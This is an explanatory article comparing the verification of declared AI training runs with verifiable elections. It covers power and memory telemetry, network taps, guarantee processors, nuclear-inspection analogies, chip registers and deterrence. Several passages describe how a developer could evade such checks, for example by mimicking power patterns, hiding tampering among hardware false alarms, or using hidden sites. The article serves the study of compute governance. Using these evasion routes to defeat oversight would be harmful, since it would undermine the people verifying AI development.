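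The third way is to compare the pattern of power use with the one the declared work should produce. Training repeats the same kind of step, so its power use rises and falls in a fairly regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a method for tracking this rhythm in the supply to a whole data centre, even as the rhythm drifts, and estimates what hiding it would cost the operator. The paper's power traces come from a mathematical model, not from a working data centre.

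*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. It cites a set of recordings from the same type of chip while it was training a model, running a model or doing non-AI work. The recordings include periods of training hidden inside work that was supposedly answering users' requests.

Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that classifying work from its power use would be hard if a state was trying to evade detection, but more feasible if the verifier could temporarily see the developer's code. Tests on one chip differ greatly from monitoring a cluster whose owner can shape its power use. A developer might also finish a declared job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual power pattern, then use the saved time for something else. A training step uses about the same power whatever text is in the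 batch, so meters can't be used to check most claims about data.

### Testing the memory

A model has to be in a chip's memory while the chip works on it, so a verifier can look for hidden work by filling the memory with random data, which the machine can't compress. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. If the machine has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the replies should take longer. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, a server can read its own main memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds, but fetching data from another server takes one or two thousand.

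*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tested this on chips that were also running language models. The largest model, with 72 billion weights, left too little room in the chip's fast memory for the test data, so part of the data ended up in slower memory. A user could pass the test only by keeping the data in fast memory, which significantly slowed the model down.

The test is most useful between jobs, because filling a machine's entire memory also erases anything left over from earlier work. The working draft estimates that filling the memory of a whole group of servers takes tens of minutes, and that filling their storage drives as well takes hours. But a chip that passes the test could be training an undeclared model within an hour.

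### Equipment that each side trusts alone

All these devices create the problem that the verifier started with. If the verifier supplies the taps, the developer may fear that they leak its secrets, and if the developer supplies them, the verifier can't believe the readings. The working draft deals with this by letting each side use its own equipment and check the other's output:

1. Passive splitters copy the data centre's traffic to taps that the verifier built and trusts.
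2. The verifier's taps send hashes out over another fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the developer a copy. It calculates the hashes itself and checks that the taps sent nothing else.
3. The taps could still signal to the verifier through tiny changes in the light or its timing. A device that the developer trusts therefore receives the hashes and sends them out again as a clean signal. Another splitter lets the verifier's equipment confirm that they haven't changed.
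4. When the verifier challenges some of the hashes, the developer brings the matching data to a secure room in its own building. Both sides' computers examine the data, and only a short result on which they agree leaves the room.

The splitters and other simple parts are the only equipment that both sides need to trust. Inspectors can take these parts to a laboratory at short notice and confirm that they contain no electronics that could be used to cheat.

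To rerun training steps in the secure room, the verifier needs powerful accelerators, and it may not trust the company that makes them. The draft proposes withholding the developer's claimed result from the accelerator. In the earlier one-weight model, a small computer that the verifier trusts would send the accelerator the old weight (2), the learning rate and the declared example (x = 1, y = 1), but not the developer's recorded result (1.6). The accelerator would return 1.8, and the small computer would find that this doesn't match the recorded result. If a corrupt accelerator had been given the recorded result, it could have returned 1.6 instead.

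This removes the easiest way to fake a match, but the check can still fail if the developer's chips and the verifier's accelerator contain the same backdoor.

For the same reason, two rivals can be better challengers than a hundred people with the same app. To cheat, a developer would have to take over equipment that its rival chose, built and guards, and keep it producing plausible hashes, because missing ones would arouse suspicion. Rivals also have opposing interests, so neither has a reason to overlook the other's mistakes.

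But rivals don't always have independent technology. If both sides buy the same programmable chip, someone who corrupted it at the factory could compromise both, so the draft calls for separate suppliers and little shared code. Anyone outside the arrangement also has to trust that the two sides aren't colluding. That is reasonable for hostile governments, but less so for a company and a regulator that wants the company to succeed.

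The design also depends on the taps covering every route by which data could leave the building. A developer might send data by radio, through the power lines or as changes in temperature. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes blocking such channels with enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, and estimates that the materials would cost less than 1 percent as much as the cluster.

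### One processor that everybody trusts

A competing approach is to develop a single device that both sides can examine and accept. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would add a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart explain that the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips it connects to.

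This has two advantages over taps on the network. The processor is beside the chip, so it could check work that never leaves the server. It could also stay with the chip if somebody moved the chip to a secret data centre, and block prohibited work there.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rival countries might come to trust such a processor. The countries could examine an existing design, but a hidden weakness might be hard to find. Many people have suspected the US National Security Agency of hiding weaknesses in two American encryption standards. If the countries design the processor together instead, each can demand a reason for every choice, and a choice with no good reason will stand out.

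They would then have to watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest one in 1,000. If somebody has compromised 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 3,000 compromised devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one rises to 95 percent. Training a large model in secret would take thousands of chips, so sampling is decent protection against it. But stealing a model may take only one compromised device, which the sample would include 0.1 percent of the time.

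The two approaches can overlap. Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each chip two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. This might raise the added cost from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, though they could put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

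The working draft recommends giving mutually trusted processors a much lower priority. It cites researchers who planted a backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that adds no components and is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The draft's case is the stronger one for the next few years, because taps can go on existing cables, whereas rival states would first have to agree on a complex chip. The guarantee processor would become more attractive if more traffic moved onto copper inside racks, where taps can't easily reach it.

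### What nuclear inspectors tried

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since around 1990. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before its owner, the host, dismantles it. Measuring the warhead's radiation would confirm this but would also reveal design secrets.

The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation and shows only "pass" or "fail". In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) explain why it has been so hard to build one that both sides accept. The host must be sure the device can't leak anything, and the inspector must be sure it has no hidden switch that produces a false pass. The inspector may want to take the device apart after using it, but by then it has handled the host's secrets.

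American, British, Norwegian and other teams built a series of prototypes. Most were meant to be simple but ended up with complex hardware or software, and one ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser found that almost thirty years of work had produced no viable system that was widely accepted.

One proposal for warhead inspections is to use the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor found in many early home computers. It has about 4,200 transistors, whereas modern processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed and mapped its whole circuit and built a working copy out of individual transistors. It is also hard to believe that anyone in the 1970s hid a backdoor in it to defeat a warhead inspection decades later.

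Kütt and Glaser connected an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s to a radiation detector. It sorts the radiation into 12 energy bands and compares each measurement, Mᵢ, with the value for a trusted reference object, Tᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

A large total means the objects differ. In tests with laboratory radiation sources instead of warheads, the device could detect subtle differences in two to three minutes. Two problems remained. The reference values are secret, so somebody has to store them safely, and the detector's add-on cards contain newer parts than the processor.

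An Apple IIe could easily compare two hashes and report whether they match, though it is far too slow to rerun training or hash a data centre's traffic. In the working draft, the small trusted computer does jobs like this comparison.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, tried to avoid measuring the secret at all. Their method compares a warhead with a reference warhead by passing neutrons through both onto arrays of detectors. Slides by Glaser (2015) set out the procedure:

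1. The host secretly loads two arrays with a "negative" of the reference warhead's image. If 1,200 neutrons should reach a certain detector, for example, the host sets its starting count to 3,800.
2. The inspector chooses at random which array goes behind which warhead.
3. After the exposure, every detector should read about 5,000, apart from random variation. The image is blank and reveals nothing about the design.

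If the test object is missing some material and 1,500 neutrons get through, that detector will read 5,300. The host could hide this by loading one array to suit the fake, but the inspector has an even chance of putting that array behind the real warhead, where it will give the wrong total. After five rounds, the chance of catching the host is about 97 percent. As in the cast-or-challenge check, this works because the host has to commit before the inspector chooses.

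The three researchers' 2014 *Nature* paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, used calculations to show that the method could detect missing material. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports that Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, later demonstrated it physically. The method shows only that two objects match, so the inspector still needs a genuine reference warhead, perhaps one chosen at random from a missile while inspectors watch. Similarly, a proof of training needs evidence that the recorded run took place.

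Governments reached arms-control agreements without solving any of these problems. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* explains that past treaties between Washington and Moscow relied mostly on verifying the destruction of missiles and bombers, partly because checking the warheads risked exposing secrets. Missiles and bombers were a good enough guide to how much damage each side could do, but this approach left large stockpiles of surplus warheads.

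### Finding all the chips

Counting chips is the closest thing in AI to counting missiles. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the accelerators and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed it. They would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few factories make advanced chips, whereas a developer could spread a training run over many small sites.

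A chip register would serve the same purpose as the ballot manifest. If the register is incomplete, even perfect evidence about the registered chips can't show that no other large run took place. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction. This is easiest for new chips. Inspectors would have to trace the millions already sold, including an estimated two million or more H100s by the end of 2024.

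Other evidence can help find what the register leaves out. Satellite images may show a large data centre, and suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment may know who bought it. Inspectors can also compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. None of these methods is reliable against someone who hides a data centre underground or disguises it as another kind of building.

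Employees may be the best source of information about a hidden site, because they can know it exists without using sensors. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, not counting most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers meet staff regularly in person, so that an employer can't easily keep a potential whistleblower away from them. Verifiers could also ask several people the same narrow questions and look for inconsistencies. But a developer could limit knowledge of the site to a small, closely watched group, and as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people need to know.

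Taps, meters and memory tests don't help with a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. With 10,000 chips like those in the earlier example, the developer could repeat the run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations there in 26 days.

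## Where does the comparison with voters break down?

An undeclared data centre has no close counterpart in an election, because officials know in advance who may vote. An honest public list of ballots can't be longer than the electoral roll. Basin and colleagues describe a property called uniqueness, which lets anyone confirm that every recorded ballot came from a different voter. They prove that where each voter can cast only one ballot, uniqueness also protects people who stay at home from a dishonest authority adding votes in their names.

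Nothing similar limits the number of training runs. Even a complete list of chips wouldn't limit it, because the same chips can carry out one run after another. A verifier also can't monitor every small group of chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s, so checks on very small clusters would extend to people's homes. Yet *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes, to be cautious, that developers will be able to spread a large run over many sites with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, a verifier that ignores small data centres could miss a large run.

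AI training has no equivalent of the voter roll, so a developer's claim that it did no undeclared work is much harder to check than an election result. The lack of a roll hardly affects a claim that the developer ran certain safety tests, because checking that claim requires evidence only about declared work.

### Who knows the right answer?

Alice can catch a cheating device because she knows that she pressed "Adams". No outsider has that kind of knowledge about a training run. A verifier can work out from the declared data what a step should produce, but it has no firsthand knowledge of which data the developer used.

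Employees come closest to Alice's position. Baker and colleagues suggest letting them check the developer's claims, much as voters check the public list. The developer would load its claims onto a computer, and employees would read the parts about their own work. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but unable to see the screen. The verifier would take only a hash of the claims, to confirm that the employees saw the same ones it had received. An employee who spotted a false claim could report it.

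The verifier could also approach people whom a cheating developer might need to recruit. For example, the developer would probably need hardware security experts to defeat monitoring devices. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 researchers in that field, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200. A verifier could plausibly contact most of the leading researchers.

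Even so, employees are a weak substitute for voters. A voter risks little by complaining, whereas speaking up could cost an engineer a career.

### The developer's stake in the claim

Election officials are supposed to be neutral, and when they aren't, the parties have good reason to watch them. A losing candidate can hire experts to examine the public evidence. An AI developer, by contrast, makes the claim about its training run, produces most of the evidence for it, and benefits if people believe it. Competitors might want to prove the claim wrong, but the developer won't show them its records.

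This makes checking harder inside one country. It matters less between hostile states, which are in much the same position as rival candidates.

### Evidence that can't go on a public list

Anyone can download an election's public list and check the count. The records of a training run are far larger, but storing them would add little to the cost of the run. A thousand checkpoints of Llama 3.1 would fill about four petabytes. At $90 for a two-terabyte drive, the price Baker and colleagues use, the drives would cost about $180,000, less than 0.2 percent of a $100 million run. Copying that much data to thousands of independent checkers would be harder, and few of them would have the chips to rerun the training.

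Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than the size of the records. The records contain the model's weights, and the training data may include medical files or classified documents. Information that shows a state is complying may also make it less secure, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. They propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where programs could examine secret records without revealing them. They think several years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, though such rules aren't verifiable today.

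Developers could reduce the risk by storing less. Baker and colleagues suggest that they delete records after a few days if nothing looks wrong, or keep only a random sample. But if the sample consisted of every record whose hash fell within a certain range, a developer could make tiny changes to an embarrassing record until its hash fell outside that range. The verifier could instead choose from a list of hashes without seeing the data, but if it chose while the work was still going on, the developer might change its behaviour in response.

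One of the main strengths of end-to-end verifiable voting is that a single competent stranger can expose a false count. Secrecy removes this strength when the claims are about AI training, because a stranger would need permission to see a training record before showing that it is false. Zero-knowledge proofs could restore public checking, but only for the claims they cover.

### Checkers who have to check

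Low participation is a much smaller problem for training runs than for elections. A law or contract can require an auditor to make 1,000 checks, and a computer can compare the results. The experiments in which voters ignored their printed ballots are therefore little help in predicting how well auditors would do.

According to the detection formula, 300 checks by one auditor have the same chance of detection as 300 checks by different voters, provided that the auditor's equipment works and the developer can't predict the auditor's choices. But the checks are more likely to share a weakness if one auditor does them all.

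### Opening the steps that count

Training has no need for receipt-freeness, the rule that makes Alice discard any ballot she opens.

VoteSecure lets voters check the ballot they cast, but the joint statement from Princeton CITP explains that a voter could install software on the second device to extract the random numbers used to encrypt her ballot. She could then prove how she voted and sell her vote, and a buyer could automate the trade on a large scale.

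A regulator, by contrast, wants the developer to be able to prove what it did. It can inspect the actual steps that produced the model, and the developer can still use the model afterwards. If something looks wrong, the regulator can ask to see more. The developer's secrets still need protection from competitors and thieves, but confidentiality only limits who sees the evidence, whereas receipt-freeness prevents voters from proving to anyone, even a judge, how they voted. The developer's ability to prove what it did is probably the verifier's biggest advantage over an election official.

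### Time to look again

An election must produce a winner by a set date, so evidence that arrives later does little to help a wronged voter. A verifier can keep examining a training run for years, if the developer keeps the records. A developer that cheats in 2026 would therefore need records that also pass checks made with the tools of 2030.

A verifier can go back to the same training data with a better test for forbidden material, or repeat a calculation on chips that didn't exist when the developer made the record. Election officials can keep ballots too, but they can't ask voters new questions about them without endangering secrecy.

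Deleting records after a few days would remove this advantage. Discovering a violation late may also be of limited use. If the developer has already released the weights, the discovery can lead to punishment, but nobody can recall every copy.

### When is cheating worth the risk?

A check that catches only some violations may still prevent most of them. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) observe that cryptographers usually plan for one of two kinds of opponent. "Semi-honest" opponents follow the rules but try to learn secrets from what they see. "Malicious" opponents will do anything, and protocols that stop them tend to be slow. Aumann and Lindell thought that many companies, politicians and diplomats fall in between, as *covert adversaries* who are willing to cheat, but not if the risk of getting caught is too high.

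Their protocols therefore only have to detect any attempt to cheat with at least a set probability, ε, called the deterrence factor. They don't have to make cheating impossible. In one protocol, one side prepares several scrambled copies of a calculation and the other opens all but one to check them. When the number of copies and a related setting are both three, the chance of catching a cheat is 50 percent. When both are ten, it is about 90 percent.

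Suppose that cheating is worth G to a developer and that getting caught costs it a penalty P. If it keeps the gain either way, the risk should deter it when

ε · P > G

Rerunning a random 5 percent of a training run has only a 5 percent chance of finding a single altered step, but that is enough to deter the developer if the penalty is more than 20 times the gain from altering it.

If a developer that gets caught also loses the gain, the condition is easier to meet:

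ε > G / (G + P)

If the penalty equals the gain from cheating, a developer that loses the gain when caught breaks even at a 50 percent chance of detection. With the same penalty, a developer that keeps the gain would be no worse off than if it had been honest, even if detection were certain. Aumann and Lindell make the same point about a bank robber, who has less to fear if he can keep the money after his arrest. A developer caught after training still has the model unless somebody can make it delete every copy, so regulators should assume that the penalty alone has to deter cheating.

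Fines alone may be too small to deter a secret training run. For a company with worldwide turnover of €50 billion, the European Union's maximum fine of 3 percent would be €1.5 billion, and a 5 percent chance of paying it costs the company €75 million on average. A secret run that put the company ahead of its competitors could easily be worth more. Losing access to the European market or losing customers' trust would be a stronger threat.

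Deterrence still suits training runs better than elections, because a developer is identifiable and has property and customers to lose, whereas someone who hacks phones from another country may never be identified. But the threat of punishment won't deter a developer that expects to be bankrupt before the penalty arrives, or a government that thinks nobody will dare to punish it.

### Turning detection into proof

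A penalty requires somebody to prove the violation. In *Calling out Cheaters*, Asharov and Orlandi noticed that in the original model of covert adversaries, a person who catches a cheat may be unable to convince anyone else, because she could have invented the incriminating messages herself. In their example, an ordinary citizen is dealing with a powerful company, and nobody would believe the citizen without proof. Alice has the same problem when she complains about her device.

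Asharov and Orlandi solve this with a protocol that gives the honest party a certificate proving the cheating. Anyone can check the certificate, and nobody can produce one against an innocent party. Public exposure is worse for the cheater than private exposure, so a lower chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Suppose a cheater gains 100 by succeeding and loses 100 if exposed privately. The chance of detection then has to exceed 50 percent. If the cheater loses 900 when exposed publicly, the chance has to exceed only 10 percent.

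Requiring each side to sign its messages isn't enough, because a cheat that receives a question it can't answer will stop replying, and the verifier will have no evidence to show a judge. Asharov and Orlandi prevent this with a method called oblivious transfer. The cheat has to submit signed answers to all the possible questions, and the verifier receives only the answer to the question it chose. The cheat never learns which question that was, so it can't choose to stop replying only when it gets one it can't answer.

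A verifier of training runs can use a simpler rule and count a missing answer as a failure. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. Developers do lose data in crashes, so the rule would be fair only if it also specified which backups to keep.

When a rerun exposes a wrong step, the developer's signed record can serve as the certificate. Any judge with suitable equipment can repeat the step, and the verifier can't have invented the record, because the developer published its hash in advance. That meets the definition of dispute resolution in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*. Showing the judge the full record would reveal the developer's weights, but the parties could instead search for the first wrong operation, as in Verde, and show only a small set of numbers.

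A claim that the record leaves something out is much harder to prove. If an employee reports a secret run, the verifier is in nearly the same position as an election official who hears that a machine switched somebody's vote. The report may be true, mistaken or malicious. Unlike the official, though, the verifier can visit the building where the run allegedly took place. To discourage false reports, Baker and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers only after someone has independently confirmed their claims.

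### Chips that make mistakes without telling anyone

Even a proven mismatch may come from silent data corruption, a hardware error that goes undetected when it happens. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report that such errors caused six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained Gemini.

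Baker and colleagues describe hardware errors as very rare, based on studies that found between about one and thirty memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. Meta's rate is higher, at about 280 interruptions per billion chip-hours, because the six interruptions occurred over about 21 million chip-hours (16,384 chips running for 54 days). Errors that didn't interrupt training would add to that. The two figures measure different kinds of error, but Meta's is the better guide to how often an honest training record will fail a check.

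Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because of such errors. They trained the same model on a faulty machine and a healthy one at the same time and compared the results. In one test, 12 of the 15 machines made errors, often in short bursts separated by long error-free periods. At worst, the errors changed the gradient of a single step by about 5 percent. Over many steps, the weights on the faulty machines drifted from the correct values, although the model's measured error during pre-training stayed similar. Some of the machines had passed their tests at first and failed only after being used for training.

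A developer may therefore not know that its record contains a wrong step. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted different parts of the calculation in small language models. Faults in the part of attention that determines which tokens are relevant to one another did the most lasting damage, but barely changed the model's measured error at the time. Faults elsewhere often caused larger jumps in error that soon faded.

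Their remedy is to calculate the vulnerable part twice, check the rest for unusual values, and rescale the gradients so that errors do less harm. This added between 1.65 and 6.76 percent to the running time on models with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights. A verifier could ask developers to take such precautions. There would then be fewer innocent mismatches, and a cheating developer would find it harder to pass off a deliberate one as innocent.

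### Hiding among the false alarms

Frequent false alarms weaken deterrence. In a 2026 online discussion of how rival states might check each other's data centres, one commenter argued that a cheat can let its violations be detected if it keeps them about as common as the usual false alarms, until the verifier gets into the habit of dismissing them.

The earlier example of a run with 120 faulty steps in 100,000 shows how serious this could be. A random sample of 1,000 steps contains 1.2 faulty ones on average. To avoid punishing honest developers, the two sides agree to tolerate up to four, a limit that an honest developer exceeds less than 1 percent of the time.

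Suppose the developer also tampers with 100 steps. If hardware never failed, a single mismatch would prove tampering, and the verifier would catch the developer 63 percent of the time. With the agreed limit of four mismatches, the verifier would catch the developer only about 7 percent of the time. Real hardware errors also come in bursts, so a fair limit might have to be even higher.

The verifier can recover much of what it has lost by investigating every mismatch, including those within the limit. If it recognises tampering half the time, the chance of catching this developer rises to about 39 percent. It could start by testing the chip that carried out the step. A defective chip may fail again, but an error caused by a cosmic ray leaves no trace in the chip. A dishonest developer could also keep a few defective chips to blame for the mismatches.

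A limit on mismatches can still be useful if it applies whatever their cause. Basin and colleagues count a voting authority as dishonest even if it departs from the procedure by accident, because the voter needs protection either way. A regulator could similarly penalise developers whose mismatches exceed a certain rate. That would give developers a reason to replace faulty chips, and no one would have to prove intent.

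All this applies to checks with an exact right answer. False alarms will probably be much more common when a verifier uses AI programs to judge whether training data broke a rule, because that judgment often depends on interpretation. The commenter was mainly worried about such programs, and an agreed limit is a poor solution for them. A cheat could choose material that looks borderline, and investigating every alarm would require people to read a lot of secret data.

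### What to do after a failed check

Election officials have few options when voters can't prove their complaints. *vVote* (2014), which describes a verifiable voting system for the Australian state of Victoria, covers the case where a voter says her receipt shows the wrong choices. Officials can't tell whether the machine failed or the voter is mistaken or dissatisfied. *vVote* recommends that they cancel that vote and give her a new ballot. A few such complaints aren't enough to take the machine out of service, but officials should investigate if there are many.

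A verifier can ask for more evidence in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest the following steps for ambiguous findings:

1. *Ask for an explanation.* Arms-control treaties have used permanent commissions of experts to clear up misunderstandings before they turn into accusations.
2. *Look harder at one place.* The verifier could sample more steps from the suspicious period or interview more of the people involved. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it recounts all the nuclear material at a site.
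3. *See more of the secrets.* A check that normally reveals only "pass" or "fail" could reveal more detail. More people could look at the records, starting with employees who already have access and ending, if necessary, with the verifier reading the developer's code.
4. *Stop the computers.* In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.
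5. *Impose part of a penalty.* This discourages a developer from adding up many ambiguous violations into a serious one.

The third step is risky because a few kilobytes, though far too little to hold a large model's weights, could reveal an algorithm or some of the training data. A dishonest verifier might exaggerate its suspicions to get that information. Both sides should therefore agree before training starts on which findings justify which step. They also need to agree on who decides, because the fourth step could cost a developer that did nothing wrong a lot of money.

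Election officials can't do the same with ballots. They may investigate the machines, but they can't make voters reveal their choices, and they have to announce a winner soon. So the verifier is in a better position than officials after a failed check, even though hardware errors cause more failures that don't involve cheating. The verifier has this advantage only for recorded steps, and only if the developer agreed to the procedure or the law requires it.

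### What a passed check settles

A correct count settles an election because, by law, the candidate with the most votes wins. When people check the count, they are therefore checking the fact that matters. The result stands even if some of them think the winner will govern badly.

A verified fact about training settles much less than a verified election result does. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model was trained with less than a certain amount of compute, or scored below a certain level on a test, doesn't show that the rule setting those limits addresses the danger it was meant for. A model can pass every check on its training record and still help someone carry out a cyberattack.

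The meaning of a compute limit also changes over time. Harack and colleagues plan for the possibility that better algorithms will quickly let developers do more with the same compute. If algorithms improved enough to halve the compute needed for a given model every year, a run just below the limit would after three years produce a model that had once taken eight times as much. A developer's true claim to have stayed below the limit would then be much less reassuring.

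Because of this looser connection, a verifier can tolerate a margin of error for compute that would be unacceptable in a close election, where a handful of switched votes can change the winner. Small differences in compute usually make only small differences to what a model can do, according to Baker and colleagues, so a developer that understates its compute by 1 percent may break the law without making the model noticeably more dangerous. The verifier must be stricter about data, since a small amount of the wrong material may be enough to plant a backdoor.

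| Feature | Election | Training run | Consequence for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on what can exist | A roll of eligible voters | No limit on undeclared runs | Harder, especially for claims that nothing else took place |
| Who knows the truth | Each voter knows her own choice | The developer and some employees | Harder |
| Who produces the evidence | Officials, with rival parties watching | Mostly the developer, which gains from the claim | Harder, though less so between rival states |
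| Who can see the evidence | Anyone | A few approved people, except for proofs and hashes | Harder |
| Who checks | Volunteers, often very few | Professionals who have to | Easier, but they may share a weakness |
| Proving a fact in confidence | Receipt-freeness forbids it for votes | Allowed | Easier |
| Time available | Until officials must declare a winner | As long as the records survive | Easier, but perhaps too late to stop a release |
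| Punishing a cheat | Attackers may be anonymous or abroad | The developer is known and has much to lose | Easier, if the penalty is large enough |
| Proving that a check failed | Often one person's word | A signed record that a judge can test | Easier for recorded steps, but not for missing ones |
| Innocent failures | Voters' mistakes and false complaints | Hardware errors and mistaken judgements by AI programs | Harder, because a cheat can hide among them |
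| What a passed check settles | Who won | One fact about how the developer trained the model | Harder to draw a useful conclusion |
| Effect of a small error | Can change the winner | Usually minor for compute, possibly serious for data | Easier for compute only |
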